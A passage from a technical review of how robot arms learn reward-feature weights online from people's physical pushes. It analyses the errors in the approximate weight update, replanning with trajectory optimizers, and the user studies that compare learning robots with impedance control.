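For the sum of squared height steps, the substitution gives the wrong sign. The level plan totals 0, the deformed path totals 0.06, and the average over all paths is 2.5. If the robot were learning this weight too, the exact gradient would be 0.06 − 2.5 = −2.44, which strengthens the penalty on roughness because the deformed path is far smoother than a typical path under the model. The update instead uses 0.06 − 0 = +0.06, which weakens the penalty. The update and the exact gradient have the same sign only if β is above about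 42. The founding studies avoid this error by fixing the weight on velocity.

Another way to avoid it is to estimate the average. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) does this by sampling from the model and climbing the estimated gradient. But the robot then has to generate sample paths at every step, while the original rule is attractive because it needs only the two paths the robot already has.

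### The terms missing from the likelihood

With the missing terms restored, the log-likelihood of one push is

ln P = θ·ΔΦ − ½gᵀM⁻¹g + ½ ln(det M) + terms without θ

At the current weights, ξ_R is the best path, so the gradient g is zero there as long as no obstacle or joint limit is holding the path in place. The term ½gᵀM⁻¹g is quadratic in g, so its slope is also zero at these weights, and leaving it out does not change the direction or size of a very small step. Further from the current weights, g grows and the term grows roughly with the square of g. This term is the part of the likelihood that penalises extreme weights, because under such weights the person should have pushed much further than they did.

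Without this term, the log-likelihood is linear in θ. If a weight of −1 fits the push well, −2 fits it better and −100 better still, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

The determinant matters when the learned weights affect the curvature of the reward. In the example, if the penalty on squared steps has strength k, ½ ln(det M) equals 2.5 ln k plus a constant. Its slope at k = 1 is 2.5, which is the amount missing from the update for that weight. The weight of mean height doesn't affect the curvature, so changing it leaves the determinant constant. A penalty for being near a laptop would generally affect the determinant, because it rises and falls along the path.

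Laplace's method normally expands a function around its own peak, as in *Laplace's Method Approximations for Probabilistic Inference in Belief Networks with Continuous Variables* (2013). The plan ξ_R is at the peak only for the current weights, but the derivation expands around it for all weights. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) expands around the demonstrated path instead and keeps both of the terms that the derivation leaves out. The resulting likelihood is higher for rewards that put the demonstration close to a peak and make that peak steep.

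Levine and Koltun's calculation takes time proportional to the length of the path if the robot's dynamics are linearised. But it needs an iterative optimiser, and it fails when the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward, where the logarithm of the determinant can be undefined. They therefore start with an artificial feature that turns every demonstration into a peak, and gradually reduce its weight to zero. This procedure would be hard to run between two control cycles.

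Li and colleagues reduce the computation for their sequences of corrections by replacing the denominator with the best score the person could have achieved under each θ, which still depends on the weights. Finding those scores is slow, but the robot can do it beforehand for a sample of possible weights and look up the results during contact.

### The size of the error

The reward in the five-waypoint example is quadratic, so Laplace's method with all its terms is exact and shows how much the short version loses. Let β be 1 and leave out the effort penalty. The gradient g is then θ/5 at every waypoint, and M is twice the velocity matrix A. The entries of A⁻¹ add up to 17.5, which gives gᵀM⁻¹g = 0.35θ², and the log-likelihood is

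ln P = −0.18θ − 0.175θ² + constant

Adding the prior and setting the derivative to zero gives the exact MAP estimate:

θ = −0.18 / (1/α + 0.35)

With α = 3, the exact estimate is −0.18/(1/3 + 0.35), or about −0.26. The update gave −0.54, about twice as large. With α = 0.1, the two nearly agree, at −0.0174 for the exact estimate and −0.018 for the update. However, a weight of −0.018 lowers the middle of the plan by only 8 millimetres, after a push of 30 centimetres. In this example, a single update that changes the plan visibly is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

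The overshoot does not necessarily make the robot behave worse. The plan dips by 12 centimetres in the middle under the exact estimate and by 24 under the update, which is closer to the 30 that the person asked for. The update happens to land near −0.18/0.35, or −0.51, the weight that best explains the push when the prior is ignored, but it would not have done so with a different α.

The more serious problem appears when the person repeats the push. If they give the same push n times while the plan stays level, the update gives −0.18nα, but the exact estimate is −0.18n/(1/α + 0.35n).

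| Number of identical pushes | Update, α = 3 | Exact MAP, α = 3 | Update, α = 0.1 | Exact MAP, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.54 | −0.26 | −0.018 | −0.0174 |
| 10 | −5.4 | −0.47 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −54 | −0.51 | −1.8 | −0.40 |

The exact estimate levels off near −0.51, the weight whose best path has the same mean height as the deformed one. Comparing the push only with other pushes gave −0.67, because the choice set then contained only straight-sided tents. The update has no such limit, and after ten pushes with α = 3, the plan would dip by 2.4 metres.

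The update is 1 + 0.35nα times the exact estimate, so a small α keeps the error small only while the number of updates, n, is also small. At α = 0.1, the update is 3.5 per cent too large after one push and 4.5 times the exact estimate after a hundred.

The failure to level off comes from probabilities that no longer add up to one. With the short denominator, their sum over all paths grows as θ moves away from its current value. At θ = −5.4 the sum is 164 times what it is at θ = 0, so the model overstates the likelihood of extreme weights.

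If a push is read cautiously, as a choice between ξ_H and ξ_R alone, the gradient is (1 − P)ΔΦ, where P is the probability that the person would prefer the deformed path. As the estimated weights come to favour that path, P rises and each further push changes the estimate less. With α = 3, the MAP estimate is −0.27 after one push, −2.2 after ten and −9.2 after a hundred. Its size still has no upper limit, but it grows far more slowly than under the update, which in effect sets P to zero for every push.

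The effort penalty also affects the error, even though λ has dropped out of the formula. If λ is 1 and distance is the sum of squared changes at the waypoints, the 0.35 in the exact solution falls to 0.076, and the exact estimate for one push with α = 3 is −0.44. A strong penalty restricts the person to paths near the plan, so ignoring the other paths causes less error. The update is therefore more accurate for a stiff arm than for one that moves easily, if the penalty reflects the real effort.

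A designer can choose α to compensate for the overshoot. In their simulations, Losey and colleagues set it so that the first update matched the exact Bayesian result for a person who follows the model, and they found only a small loss in performance compared with the full QMDP solution. In the five-waypoint example, matching the exact estimate of −0.26 requires a step size of 1.46. A second identical push then takes the weight to −0.53, whereas the exact estimate is −0.35. The exact estimate moves less with each push because earlier pushes have reduced the uncertainty about the weight, and a fixed step size can't reproduce this.

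### One long push counted many times

A robot can easily make a hundred updates in one task, even though people don't usually push its arm that many times. Bajcsy and colleagues run the update at every time step while the person is pushing. If the controller has 100 time steps a second, a one-second push produces 100 updates, so the bottom row of the table describes a single push.

The measurements are far from conditionally independent, because the person decided only once to press the mug down and the force barely changes in a hundredth of a second. The derivation counts each measurement as a new decision. Restoring the missing terms would not fix this. With α = 0.1, the exact estimate goes from −0.0174 for one measurement to −0.40 for a hundred. The estimate stays within its limit of −0.51, but its calculated uncertainty would still be far too small.

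Replanning doesn't automatically stop the growth either. The robot makes each new ξ_H by deforming its latest plan, and for a feature such as mean height, the difference between the two paths depends only on the force. A constant force therefore produces the same −0.18 at every update, however low the plan is. If the robot instead kept the first ξ_H as a fixed target and replanned after every small step, the difference would shrink. At a weight of −0.2, the plan's mean height would be 7 centimetres lower, leaving a difference of 11 centimetres. The weight would eventually settle at −0.51, as gradient steps should.

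In the actual loop, the person has to stop the growth by easing off as the arm moves where they want it. This works if they notice the change and react quickly, but not if they are leaning on the arm or keep pressing for half a second after the plan has changed.

Counting every time step also makes learning depend on the controller's speed. A robot that updates 1,000 times a second learns ten times as much from the same push as one that updates 100 times a second. The weight update has no factor for the time between updates, unlike Losey and O'Malley's formula for bending paths. A designer can add one by setting α to a fixed rate per second multiplied by the length of a time step. The robot could also make one update for the whole push after the person lets go, but then the plan would not change during the push.

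Limiting the weights prevents the worst results. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on learning preferences from human input, restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1, and maximum margin planning has an optional step that moves the weights back inside any limits the designer sets. If θ could not fall below −1 in the five-waypoint example, a long enough push would always leave it at −1, whether the person had pressed the mug down by 10 centimetres or 30.

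## Replanning while the robot is moving

After a weight update, the arm is still following the path that was best under the old weights. Losey and colleagues write the search for a new one as a single line:

ξ_R ← arg max over ξ of θ·Φ(ξ)

Finding that maximum takes time, and meanwhile the arm keeps moving, usually with a hand on it.

### From a new weight to a new path

Replanning in the five-waypoint example requires no search. Changing the heights by V changes the reward by (θ/5) times the sum of the changes, minus VᵀAV. Setting the gradient to zero gives V = (θ/10)A⁻¹**1**, where **1** is again a column of ones. This formula gives the new plan in the last row of the table at the updated weight, θ = −0.54.

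| Waypoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan (cm) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deformed path (cm) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| New plan (cm) | 26.5 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 26.5 |

The new plan is a smooth bow because the weight on mean height pulls on all five waypoints equally, whereas the push acted on only one. Under the new weight, the bow scores 0.051 more than the level path, and the tent scores only 0.037 more. The person pressed the mug down to 10 centimetres. The new plan passes at 15.7 centimetres at the point of the push, but is lower than the tent everywhere else.

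A learned weight can also move parts of the path that the deformation left alone. Suppose two posts stand beside the path, at waypoints 2 and 4, and the feature is the path's total clearance from them. Someone pushes the arm 20 centimetres away from the first post, and the robot uses the identity norm, so no other waypoint moves. The feature difference is 0.2 metres, and with α = 1 the weight rises from 0 to 0.2. If the penalty on squared steps is still −1, the best path now shifts outward by 10, 20, 20, 20 and 10 centimetres at waypoints 1 to 5. The arm passes 20 centimetres farther from both posts, although nobody pushed it away from the second.

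This is an advantage only if the person feels the same way about both posts. If the first is a hot lamp and the second a coat stand, the robot's detour around the coat stand is unnecessary, and it can't learn to treat the two differently while a single feature covers both.

### How a trajectory optimizer works

Without obstacles, the reward in these examples has a single peak, and solving one set of linear equations finds it. Obstacles make the problem non-convex: a path can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of two good paths may go straight through the middle. Losey and colleagues suggest TrajOpt for this, a program by Schulman, Duan and colleagues (2014), in *Motion planning with sequential convex optimization and convex collision checking*. It replaces the hard problem with a series of easy ones:

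1. Around the present path, the program approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones. This gives a convex problem with no false peaks.
2. It solves that problem inside a trust region, a limit on how far each waypoint may move, because the approximation is only good nearby. If the true objective improves by enough of the predicted amount, the program accepts the step and enlarges the region. Otherwise it shrinks the region and tries again.
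3. It repeats both steps until the path stops changing. If the path still violates a constraint, the program raises the penalty for violations and starts again from there.

The collision penalty grows in proportion to how deep the robot is inside an obstacle. Suppose a box 25 centimetres tall stands under the middle waypoint, where the new plan would pass at a height of 15.7 centimetres. With a penalty of 0.05 per metre, the best path still cuts about 5.5 centimetres into the box. Doubling the penalty to 0.1 reduces this to 1.8 centimetres, and any penalty above 0.124 brings the waypoint exactly level with the top of the box. If the penalty grew with the square of the depth instead, every finite value would leave the path slightly inside the box.

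The corrected path's middle waypoint is at 25 centimetres but the neighbouring ones are at 24.6, so the mug would still clip the edges of the box between waypoints. TrajOpt avoids this by checking the whole volume the robot sweeps through between consecutive waypoints. It can therefore work with few waypoints, which helps make it fast. Schulman and colleagues report that it solves typical arm-planning problems in 100 to 200 milliseconds on a 3.5-gigahertz desktop processor.

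### Two loops at different speeds

The algorithm of Losey and colleagues replans at every time step. At 100 steps per second, this leaves at most 10 milliseconds for planning, but TrajOpt needs 100 to 200 milliseconds. In practice, the planner therefore has to run in parallel with the controller. A controller running at 1,000 cycles per second completes 100 to 200 cycles on the old plan before TrajOpt produces a new one.

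Planners have become faster. *HERO* (2026) reports that a humanoid grasping objects takes about 20 milliseconds to replan the rest of a movement with the planner cuRobo. The robot replans only once every six seconds, to correct its own drift rather than to respond to pushes, but that speed would allow up to 50 new plans a second.

A slow planner also distorts learning. Suppose the designer chooses α so that a steady push changes the weight by −0.54 per second. If planning takes 200 milliseconds, the weight changes by a further −0.108 before the arm begins to respond. Even if the person lets go as soon as the arm responds, the next plan will be another 4.9 centimetres lower in the middle. The robot could stop updating its weights during planning, but it would then ignore part of the push.

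Another way to save time is to replan only after the weights have changed noticeably. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes such event-triggered replanning as a way to reduce computation, and recommends handling small offsets within the current movement. For pushes, the threshold has to be low, because a person who feels no response to a gentle correction will probably press harder, and the robot will count the extra force as further evidence.

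### Changing plans under someone's hand

In the mug example, the person is holding the arm 10 centimetres above the table when the planned height at that point drops from 40 centimetres to 15.7. With the usual stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the spring's upward force falls from 60 newtons to 11 within one control cycle. The person is still pressing down with 60 newtons, so the arm lurches towards the table.

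Losey and O'Malley observe that TrajOpt and similar optimizers were not designed for physical interaction. The deformations Losey and O'Malley use keep the force continuous by leaving the plan's current position and speed unchanged. Replanning generally changes both, and the published learning algorithm has no transition step, so the controller switches to the new plan at the next time step.

A designer can add a transition by limiting how fast the controller's target may move. *HERO* similarly limits corrections to the robot's hand target to 5 millimetres per step. With that limit and 50 steps a second, as on that robot, the 24-centimetre drop would take about a second, and the spring force would change by only 1 newton per step. Frequent replanning also helps. If the weight changes by −0.54 per second and a new plan arrives ten times a second, each plan lowers the middle waypoint by 2.4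 centimetres and changes the force by about 5 newtons.

The robot must also check the transition from the old plan to the new one for collisions. Two safe plans may have an obstacle between them, and a gradual change from one to the other would then move the arm into it.

### Replanning from the start or from the arm's position

Losey and colleagues always replan from the original start, even though they acknowledge that planning from the arm's current state to the goal would save time. They do this because if each new plan began at the arm's actual position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance from the arm. Without resistance, the person couldn't easily tell what the robot now plans to do, or whether it needs another correction.

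The next table compares the options when a person is holding the arm 10 centimetres above the tabletop at the middle waypoint, with θ = −0.54. The last row is a compromise that starts the new path where the arm should be under the old plan.

| New plan begins at | Planned heights at waypoints 3, 4 and 5 (cm) | Spring force on the hand (N) |
|---|---|---|
| The original start | 15.7, 18.4, 26.5 | 11 |
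| The arm's actual position | 10, 14.6, 24.6 | 0 |
| The old plan's present position | 40, 34.6, 34.6 | 60 |

With the original start, the force drops from 60 newtons to 11, from which the person can tell that the robot has largely accepted the correction but would still carry the mug about 6 centimetres higher. Planning from the arm's position removes this signal. It gives the lowest path, but only partly because of learning. Even with a weight of zero, the plan would continue through 20 and 30 centimetres, because that is the smoothest way to the goal from where the person has pushed the arm. The compromise avoids any jump in force, but the new weight barely changes it this late in the path.

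The case for force feedback is plausible, but Losey and colleagues did not compare the two ways of replanning in an experiment. Participants also found the learning robot no more predictable than one with impedance control alone. The force depends only on how far the plan is from the hand at that moment, so someone who feels 11 newtons beside the first post learns nothing about what the robot will do at the second. More feedback does not always help. Losey and O'Malley cite a study by Kucukyilmaz and colleagues in which people performed worse when visual and vibrating signals indicated whether the robot was leading or following.

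Replanning from the beginning has two drawbacks. The planner does the same amount of work near the goal as at the outset, although only a few waypoints still matter. The new plan also doesn't match what has already happened, since it puts the mug at 26.5 and 18.4 centimetres over the first two waypoints, where the arm actually carried it at 40. Those waypoints still enter the feature totals, so a later push can teach the robot something false about a laptop it has already passed. The robot could avoid learning this by planning from start to goal but adding up the features only from the present waypoint onwards, though the person would still feel the spring.

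The robot can largely avoid both problems by waiting to replan until the person has finished the correction. In the user study *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the arm followed the participant's force during a correction. It then planned a path from its new position to the nearest target, keeping the gripper at the angle the person had left it in. The plan therefore doesn't change while the person is holding the arm, but they can judge the robot's response only after letting go.

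### Local optima and sudden flips

TrajOpt finds a path that no small change would improve, which isn't always the best path. The result depends on the starting path, and some starting paths lead to a solution that still collides. Schulman and colleagues show how this happens. If two neighbouring waypoints inside an obstacle have their nearest exits on opposite sides, the optimizer pushes them apart and neither gets out. Several obstacles can also trap the robot between them, and different links of the same arm may need to move in conflicting directions.

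Schulman and colleagues advise running the optimizer from several starting paths, or from one found by a sampling-based planner, which connects random collision-free positions. *Improving Trajectory Optimization using a Roadmap Framework* (2018) combines TrajOpt with a roadmap, a network of paths through free space, for the same purpose. These remedies take extra time, which a robot in contact with a person can't easily spare.

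*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) treats planning as a shortest-path problem over a graph of convex regions. A convex approximation of this problem is usually close enough that rounding its solution gives the best path overall, along with a bound on the possible error. The objectives cover the path's shape, duration and speed. A learned penalty for being near a laptop is harder to include, because it can make the objective non-convex.

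A poor local optimum can also corrupt the weights. The update rule assumes that the plan is the best path under the current weights, so it changes the weights even when the actual problem is a failed search. Suppose θ is already −0.54, but the planner stops at a poor local optimum and returns the level path. The person pushes the mug down by 30 centimetres, and the robot changes θ to −1.08. When the planner later finds the true optimum, the path dips by 49 centimetres, which is below the tabletop unless a collision constraint prevents it.

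A planner that always finds the best path can instead switch to a very different path after a small correction. Suppose that, seen from above, a vase stands on the straight line at the middle waypoint, so the arm must pass at least 20 centimetres to the left of the line or 22 to the right. A person sits on the left, and the feature is how far to the right the path runs on average. When the feature's weight is zero, the left route is slightly better because the detour is smaller, but the right route becomes better once the weight exceeds 0.022. With α = 3 and the velocity norm, a push that moves the middle waypoint 1.3 centimetres to the right is enough to make the best path jump 42 centimetres to the other side of the vase.

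Early in the movement, this would only surprise the person. But if the arm is already beside the vase, the spring will pull it with 84 newtons towards the new plan, which is on the other side of the vase. Replanning from the original start makes this more likely, because the new plan is for an arm that took the right-hand side from the beginning. An optimizer that starts from the previous plan would probably stay in a local optimum on the left and so avoid hitting the vase. A more deliberate safeguard is to change sides only if the new route is better by a clear margin and the arm can still reach it safely.

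Yu, Harithas and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Overlap Partial Inversion*, describe a similar dilemma for a humanoid that pushes a shopping cart and learns how the cart's wheels behave as it goes. Changing the plan whenever the robot's estimate shifts disrupts the manoeuvre, but keeping the plan leaves the robot on a path that the evidence has ruled out. Their learned planner revises the plan while the cart keeps moving. Over 18 simulated goals, it reduced final position error by about 33 per cent and direction error by about 47 per cent compared with a method that revised every plan to the same depth. The evidence in these tests came from the cart rather than a person, but a robot that learns from a person's pushes faces the same choice after every update.

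### Adapting the motion without learning general weights

Some methods avoid the planning step by changing the motion directly. Losey and colleagues describe work by Khoramshahi and Billard (2019) in which the robot's motion comes from a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position. The robot adjusts the rule's parameters in real time to reduce the difference between its motion and the person's corrections. There is no planning delay because the rule already specifies how to continue from wherever the person releases the arm. Losey and O'Malley's later method for learning the correct trajectory likewise fits the parameters of a desired path to the corrections.

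This is more direct for someone who wants one particular path. A fitted path can pass through the 10 centimetres that the person showed, whereas the learned reward leads to 15.7. But a correction at the first post does not teach such a robot to keep away from the second. In simulation, Losey and colleagues tested the simplest version of direct adaptation, in which the robot adopted each deformed path as its new plan. The simulated person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. A robot that learned from the corrections did this by itself after four of them, while the one that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort.

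According to Losey and colleagues, the robot in Yin, Melo and colleagues (2019) still uses rewards, but it learns a small set of candidates beforehand and switches between them when someone corrects it. If the mug robot stored only the weights 0 and −0.54, it could plan both paths in advance and respond to a push at once. It would also be less likely to learn an absurd weight from a long push. However, a person who wanted the mug 12 centimetres lower could get only the level path or one that dips by 24 centimetres.

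### Predictive control and recent contact-driven planners

Model predictive control brings planning and control closer together by planning a short stretch of movement, carrying out the first moment of it, and then planning again from the robot's new state. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* runs such a controller 100 times a second above an inner loop that runs 1,000 times a second, which is fast enough for learning from pushes. But this controller uses its speed to cancel pushes, so the arm barely moves. A robot could still measure the force and learn from it, but the person would feel as if they were pushing against a wall.

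Song and colleagues point to a method by Xie and colleagues (2024) that does let people change a predictive controller's behavior. It learns safety constraints from the direction of a person's corrections and adds them to the controller's optimization. Song and colleagues think these constraints depend too much on the task and require frequent corrections. They similarly object to reward learning on the grounds that a few pushes can't convey a complex objective. Their own planner therefore learns nothing lasting, so the person has to help again if the same situation arises on the next run.

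Other recent robots replan when they meet unexpected resistance. In *Body-Grounded Replanning for Physically Adaptive Manipulation* (2026), a robot changes its strategy when its joints strain or its progress stalls, for example while opening a box lid. The new strategy relieved the strain or restarted progress. A hand pressing on the arm can produce similar signals but calls for a different response. If a lid is stuck, the robot should look for another way to do the same task, whereas a push may mean that its objective is wrong. A robot that works among both people and objects has to identify the source of a force before deciding whether to change its feature weights or only its path.

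## Tests of the complete loop

Researchers have compared the complete loop with three alternatives: a fuller solution of the same learning problem, a robot that deforms its trajectory without learning a reward, and an arm under ordinary impedance control. Only the comparison with impedance control had real people working with the reward-learning robot.

### A fuller solution on a small problem

To measure the loss from the approximations made after QMDP in deriving the weight update, Losey and colleagues simulated a point robot carrying a cup of coffee across a plane. The robot knew two features, path length and distance from the table. It started with a straight path, but the simulated person wanted the cup lower. Only the weight of the table feature was unknown, and its true value was 1.

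One robot used the approximate weight update. Another used QMDP with a full belief over only two possible weights, 0 and 1, and a starting probability of 0.1 for the true one. A third used impedance control and did not learn. When the simulated person chose forces according to the observation model, normalized regret was 0.62 with the weight update and 0.55 with QMDP, so the weight update lost about 13 per cent more reward.

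The researchers also simulated a person who does not follow the model and guides the arm back whenever it strays too far from the ideal path. QMDP again did slightly better, because this person had to correct it at one fewer time step. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible compared with the much larger regret of impedance control.

The approximations are unlikely to do much harm in a problem this small. When a weight can only be 0 or 1, the whole belief is one number, the probability that the weight is 1. The weight update also keeps one number, and the researchers had chosen its step size so that the two numbers agreed after the first push.

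With several features, a belief can hold information that a list of weights can't. Suppose someone may want the mug lower, closer to them, or both, and the robot gives each wish an independent probability of 0.1. The first push brings the mug both lower and closer, and is nine times as likely from a person with at least one of the wishes as from a person with neither. Both probabilities rise to 0.36. The second push only lowers the mug, and is nine times as likely from someone who wants it lower as from someone who doesn't. The probability of "lower" rises to 0.83, and the probability of "closer" falls to 0.17, because the wish for a lower mug now explains the first push as well. The weight update can't revise "closer" this way, because the second push didn't change the mug's distance from the person, so the weight of that feature stays where the first push left it.

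Larger problems are difficult to test because the belief grows quickly with the number of weights. With ten possible values per weight, three weights give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. QMDP also isn't the best possible solution, so the comparison doesn't measure how much both robots lose by never testing the person's reactions.

### Learning or bending the path

In the laptop simulation from the previous section, both robots spread each push along the path in the same way. The only difference was that one adopted the deformed path and the other learned from it. The deforming robot's path bent gradually over the seven corrections that Losey and colleagues plot, while the learning robot needed only four corrections.

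According to one sentence in the paper, the person put in more effort with the learning robot. This is probably a mistake, since it was less effort according to both the results figure's caption and the conclusion.

The simulated person's ideal path favored the learning robot because it was the best path under that robot's own two features. The learning robot had to find only one number to reproduce the whole path, while the deforming robot had to build it from separate deformations.

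When Losey and O'Malley published their deformation method, they listed a comparison with learning and replanning as future work. They suggested that deformation might be more intuitive, as well as faster. In their 2019 study on the wrist robot, they compared deformation with a different kind of learning, which uses no reward function. Each push directly changes the learned parameters of the path, such as the radius and centre of a circle.

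A screen showed participants the correct path. The robot began with a path that was far off, slightly off, or right in shape but wrong in timing. It also had some parameters it didn't need, so that a careless push could teach it something false. In all three tasks, learning led to lower cost and less pushing time than deformation. Participants rated the learning robot 5.8 out of 7 for predictability and the deforming robot 3.7, which goes against the idea that deformation is more intuitive.

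Learning did less well when compared with an arm that only gave way to the hand. It led to lower cost and less interaction time in the two tasks about the path's shape, but not in the timing task. Participants found the arm about equally easy to correct in both conditions, rating it 5.1 when it learned and 4.9 when it only gave way.

The study shows that a learning robot can outperform deformation with real users, but it doesn't show that learning a reward would do so. The researchers left out replanning because they wanted methods that respond within a millisecond. They did include it in a simulation of a stirring motion, where a robot that learned an objective and replanned was about as accurate as their own method but took 86 milliseconds per update instead of 0.02. They acknowledge that this delay may not matter for tasks with two or three features.

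### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

The main evidence from real users is the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, in which ten people corrected a JACO2 arm as it carried a cup. In each of three tasks, the robot had the wrong weight for one feature, so it tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each movement lasted 15 seconds.

Participants did a practice task and then attempted each of the three tasks twice with the learning robot and twice with the impedance-controlled robot. The researchers varied which robot came first. The impedance-controlled robot ran the same program without the weight update, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning and replanning. Before each task, the researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to make the robot follow the desired path with as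 little pushing as possible.

Learning reduced total effort (F(1,116) = 86.3), time spent pushing (F(1,116) = 75.5) and task cost (F(1,116) = 21.9), all with p < 0.0001. Task cost was the difference between the path's value and the desired path's value on the feature that needed correcting. Performance improved slightly on the second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

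The figure of 116 comes from treating all 120 trials as separate observations, although each person contributed 12 of them. This probably makes the p-values too small. Differences this large would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis, and the ratings, which the researchers tested as F(1,9), show differences in the same direction.

| Rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning | p-value |
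|---|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Robot worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Robot's response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

The ratings for understanding and effort were almost certain to favor the learning robot. The understanding scale includes the statement "The robot learned from my corrections", which is false of any impedance controller. The effort scale covers whether people had to keep correcting the robot, which they must do if the arm always returns to its old path. These ratings confirm that participants noticed the learning. Predictability was a fairer comparison, because a robot can be predictable without learning, and the learning robot did not score higher on it.

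One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. A sudden change of plan would feel like this, whether the cause was the missing transition between plans or a jump to the other side of an obstacle. The study didn't record which of these happened, if either did.

As in the first wrist-robot experiment, a softer spring might have achieved part of the reduction in effort. The 2019 ratings for ease of correction suggest that an arm that gave way completely might have too. The reduction in pushing time would be harder to explain this way, because people still have to guide an arm that gives way.

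With only one unknown weight per task, the robot couldn't blame the wrong feature for a push. Any push that brought the cup closer to the table moved the weight in the right direction, whatever it did to the cup's angle. In a household task with many features, working out which one the person cares about may be the hardest part of learning. (Losey and colleagues' second study, with 12 people, had two features that could change and compared updating one weight per push with updating both.)

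As in Zhang and Dragan's study of norms, the researchers assigned the objective, so participants were copying a path they had just seen. People with their own preferences may be less consistent, or may change their minds once they see the robot's new path. All ten participants had technical backgrounds and came from the Berkeley community, so they may have found it easier than most people to guess how a learning algorithm would respond to a push.

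Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, raise a further concern about methods that learn from the size of a correction. They argue that people have to choose the size carefully and can easily correct too much. Their own method uses only the direction. The Berkeley study's cost is an absolute difference, so a cup 10 centimetres too low counts the same as one 10 centimetres too high. We therefore can't tell from it how often people overshot.

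### More features and another laboratory

The longer paper by Losey and colleagues reports the 2017 experiment again as its user study of impedance control, with the same ten people and results. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with the same learning method.

*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tested related methods on harder tasks. Two of the four researchers, Bajcsy and Losey, had worked on the original method. Twelve people corrected a seven-joint Franka arm that had three or four unknown weights, which were set to random values at the start of each trial. The arm carried a cup near a plate and a pitcher. Participants had to teach it which objects to approach or avoid and, in two of the three tasks, how to hold the cup.

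The study compared three update rules. One changed a single weight at a time, and another ignored pushes that none of the robot's features could explain. The third, StROL, corrected the original update by adding a term that a neural network had learned beforehand from simulated people. All three compared the state the arm reached with the person's help to the state it would have reached alone, so they didn't need to deform a whole path.

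StROL had lower regret and required less correction time than the two older rules. With the older rules, some participants pushed for a long time and the robot still performed badly, and some gave up after a few corrections. Nobody had reported this in the Berkeley study, which used one weight per task. The difference suggests that success with one weight doesn't necessarily carry over to three or four, even with rules designed to cope with imperfect pushes.

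StROL had an advantage in two of the three tasks because the researchers had included the desired behaviour among the likely objectives during its training. The user study also did not test the original update. In a simulation that did, StROL performed better than the original update when people behaved roughly as StROL's training assumed, but the two did not differ significantly when StROL had trained on the wrong set of likely objectives (p = 0.40).

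*Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, by Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons of Pennsylvania State University, is the closest thing to an independent replication. Eight people corrected a seven-joint Kuka arm while it put a peg in a hole, poured from a cup, or drew and erased a square. The experiment compared a robot under impedance control with one that learned during the movement.

This robot learns how to divide its time among different parts of the workspace. It summarises each path as Fourier coefficients, which describe where the hand spends time. After a push, it adds the deformed path's coefficients to its description of the task and gives those of the original plan a negative weight. The calculation resembles Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), with Fourier coefficients as the features, but it produces a target distribution instead of reward weights.

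In every trial with learning, people spent less time pushing than the average without it. Pushing time also fell between the third and eighth trials in most tasks, though practice may explain some of the drop. In the peg task it stayed roughly flat. A separate experiment on delivering a cup gives some independent support for learning from negative examples. After four corrections, performance was about 20 per cent better when the robot also treated its own uncorrected motion as something to avoid than when it learned from the deformed path alone.

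The same study found that participants spent about as long correcting error-free movements as faulty ones, and sometimes pushed harder on the error-free ones. The Berkeley design would have hidden this problem. Pang and colleagues think people had begun to expect mistakes. A robot that treats every push as evidence would learn from these corrections too, and could get worse at a task it was already doing well.

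### Larger studies without online learning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have involved many more people, but mostly with robots that didn't learn during the task. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. The researchers told them the arm was learning in real time, but it followed preset waypoints. Without correction, it would have succeeded in 25 per cent of trials for half the participants and 75 per cent for the others.

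People in this study had to judge for themselves whether the robot was wrong, whereas those in the Berkeley study knew in advance that it was. They tended to withhold necessary corrections from the poor robot (p < 0.0001) and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the good robot (p = 0.0171). The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. If the same happens with a robot that really learns, the robot may get too few corrections at first, when it needs them most, and too many later. More precise corrections took more physical effort, which supports one assumption of the observation model, that people trade effort against precision.

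*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes the largest collection of corrections, with 3,585 from 120 people over 7,435 episodes. This collection has the same limitation, since the arm again followed preset waypoints while participants believed it was learning. Wang and Fitzgerald drew their corrections from this collection.

Other recent work still models the reward as a weighted sum of features but changes how people teach it to the robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people gave corrective demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and the researchers fitted the reward afterwards. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the weights come from demonstrations, and people give corrections verbally. Abi Nader and colleagues kept the online update in their 2025 study, but their participants steered a simulated car.

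Recorded corrections are useful for comparing observation models because every model can be applied to the same pushes. But the robot never changed its plan in response to a push, so the recordings can't be used to test whether learning would have made the next push unnecessary. Wang and Fitzgerald leave that test to future work, in which a robot would use the learned values during physical interaction.

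## When repeated updates reach the right weights

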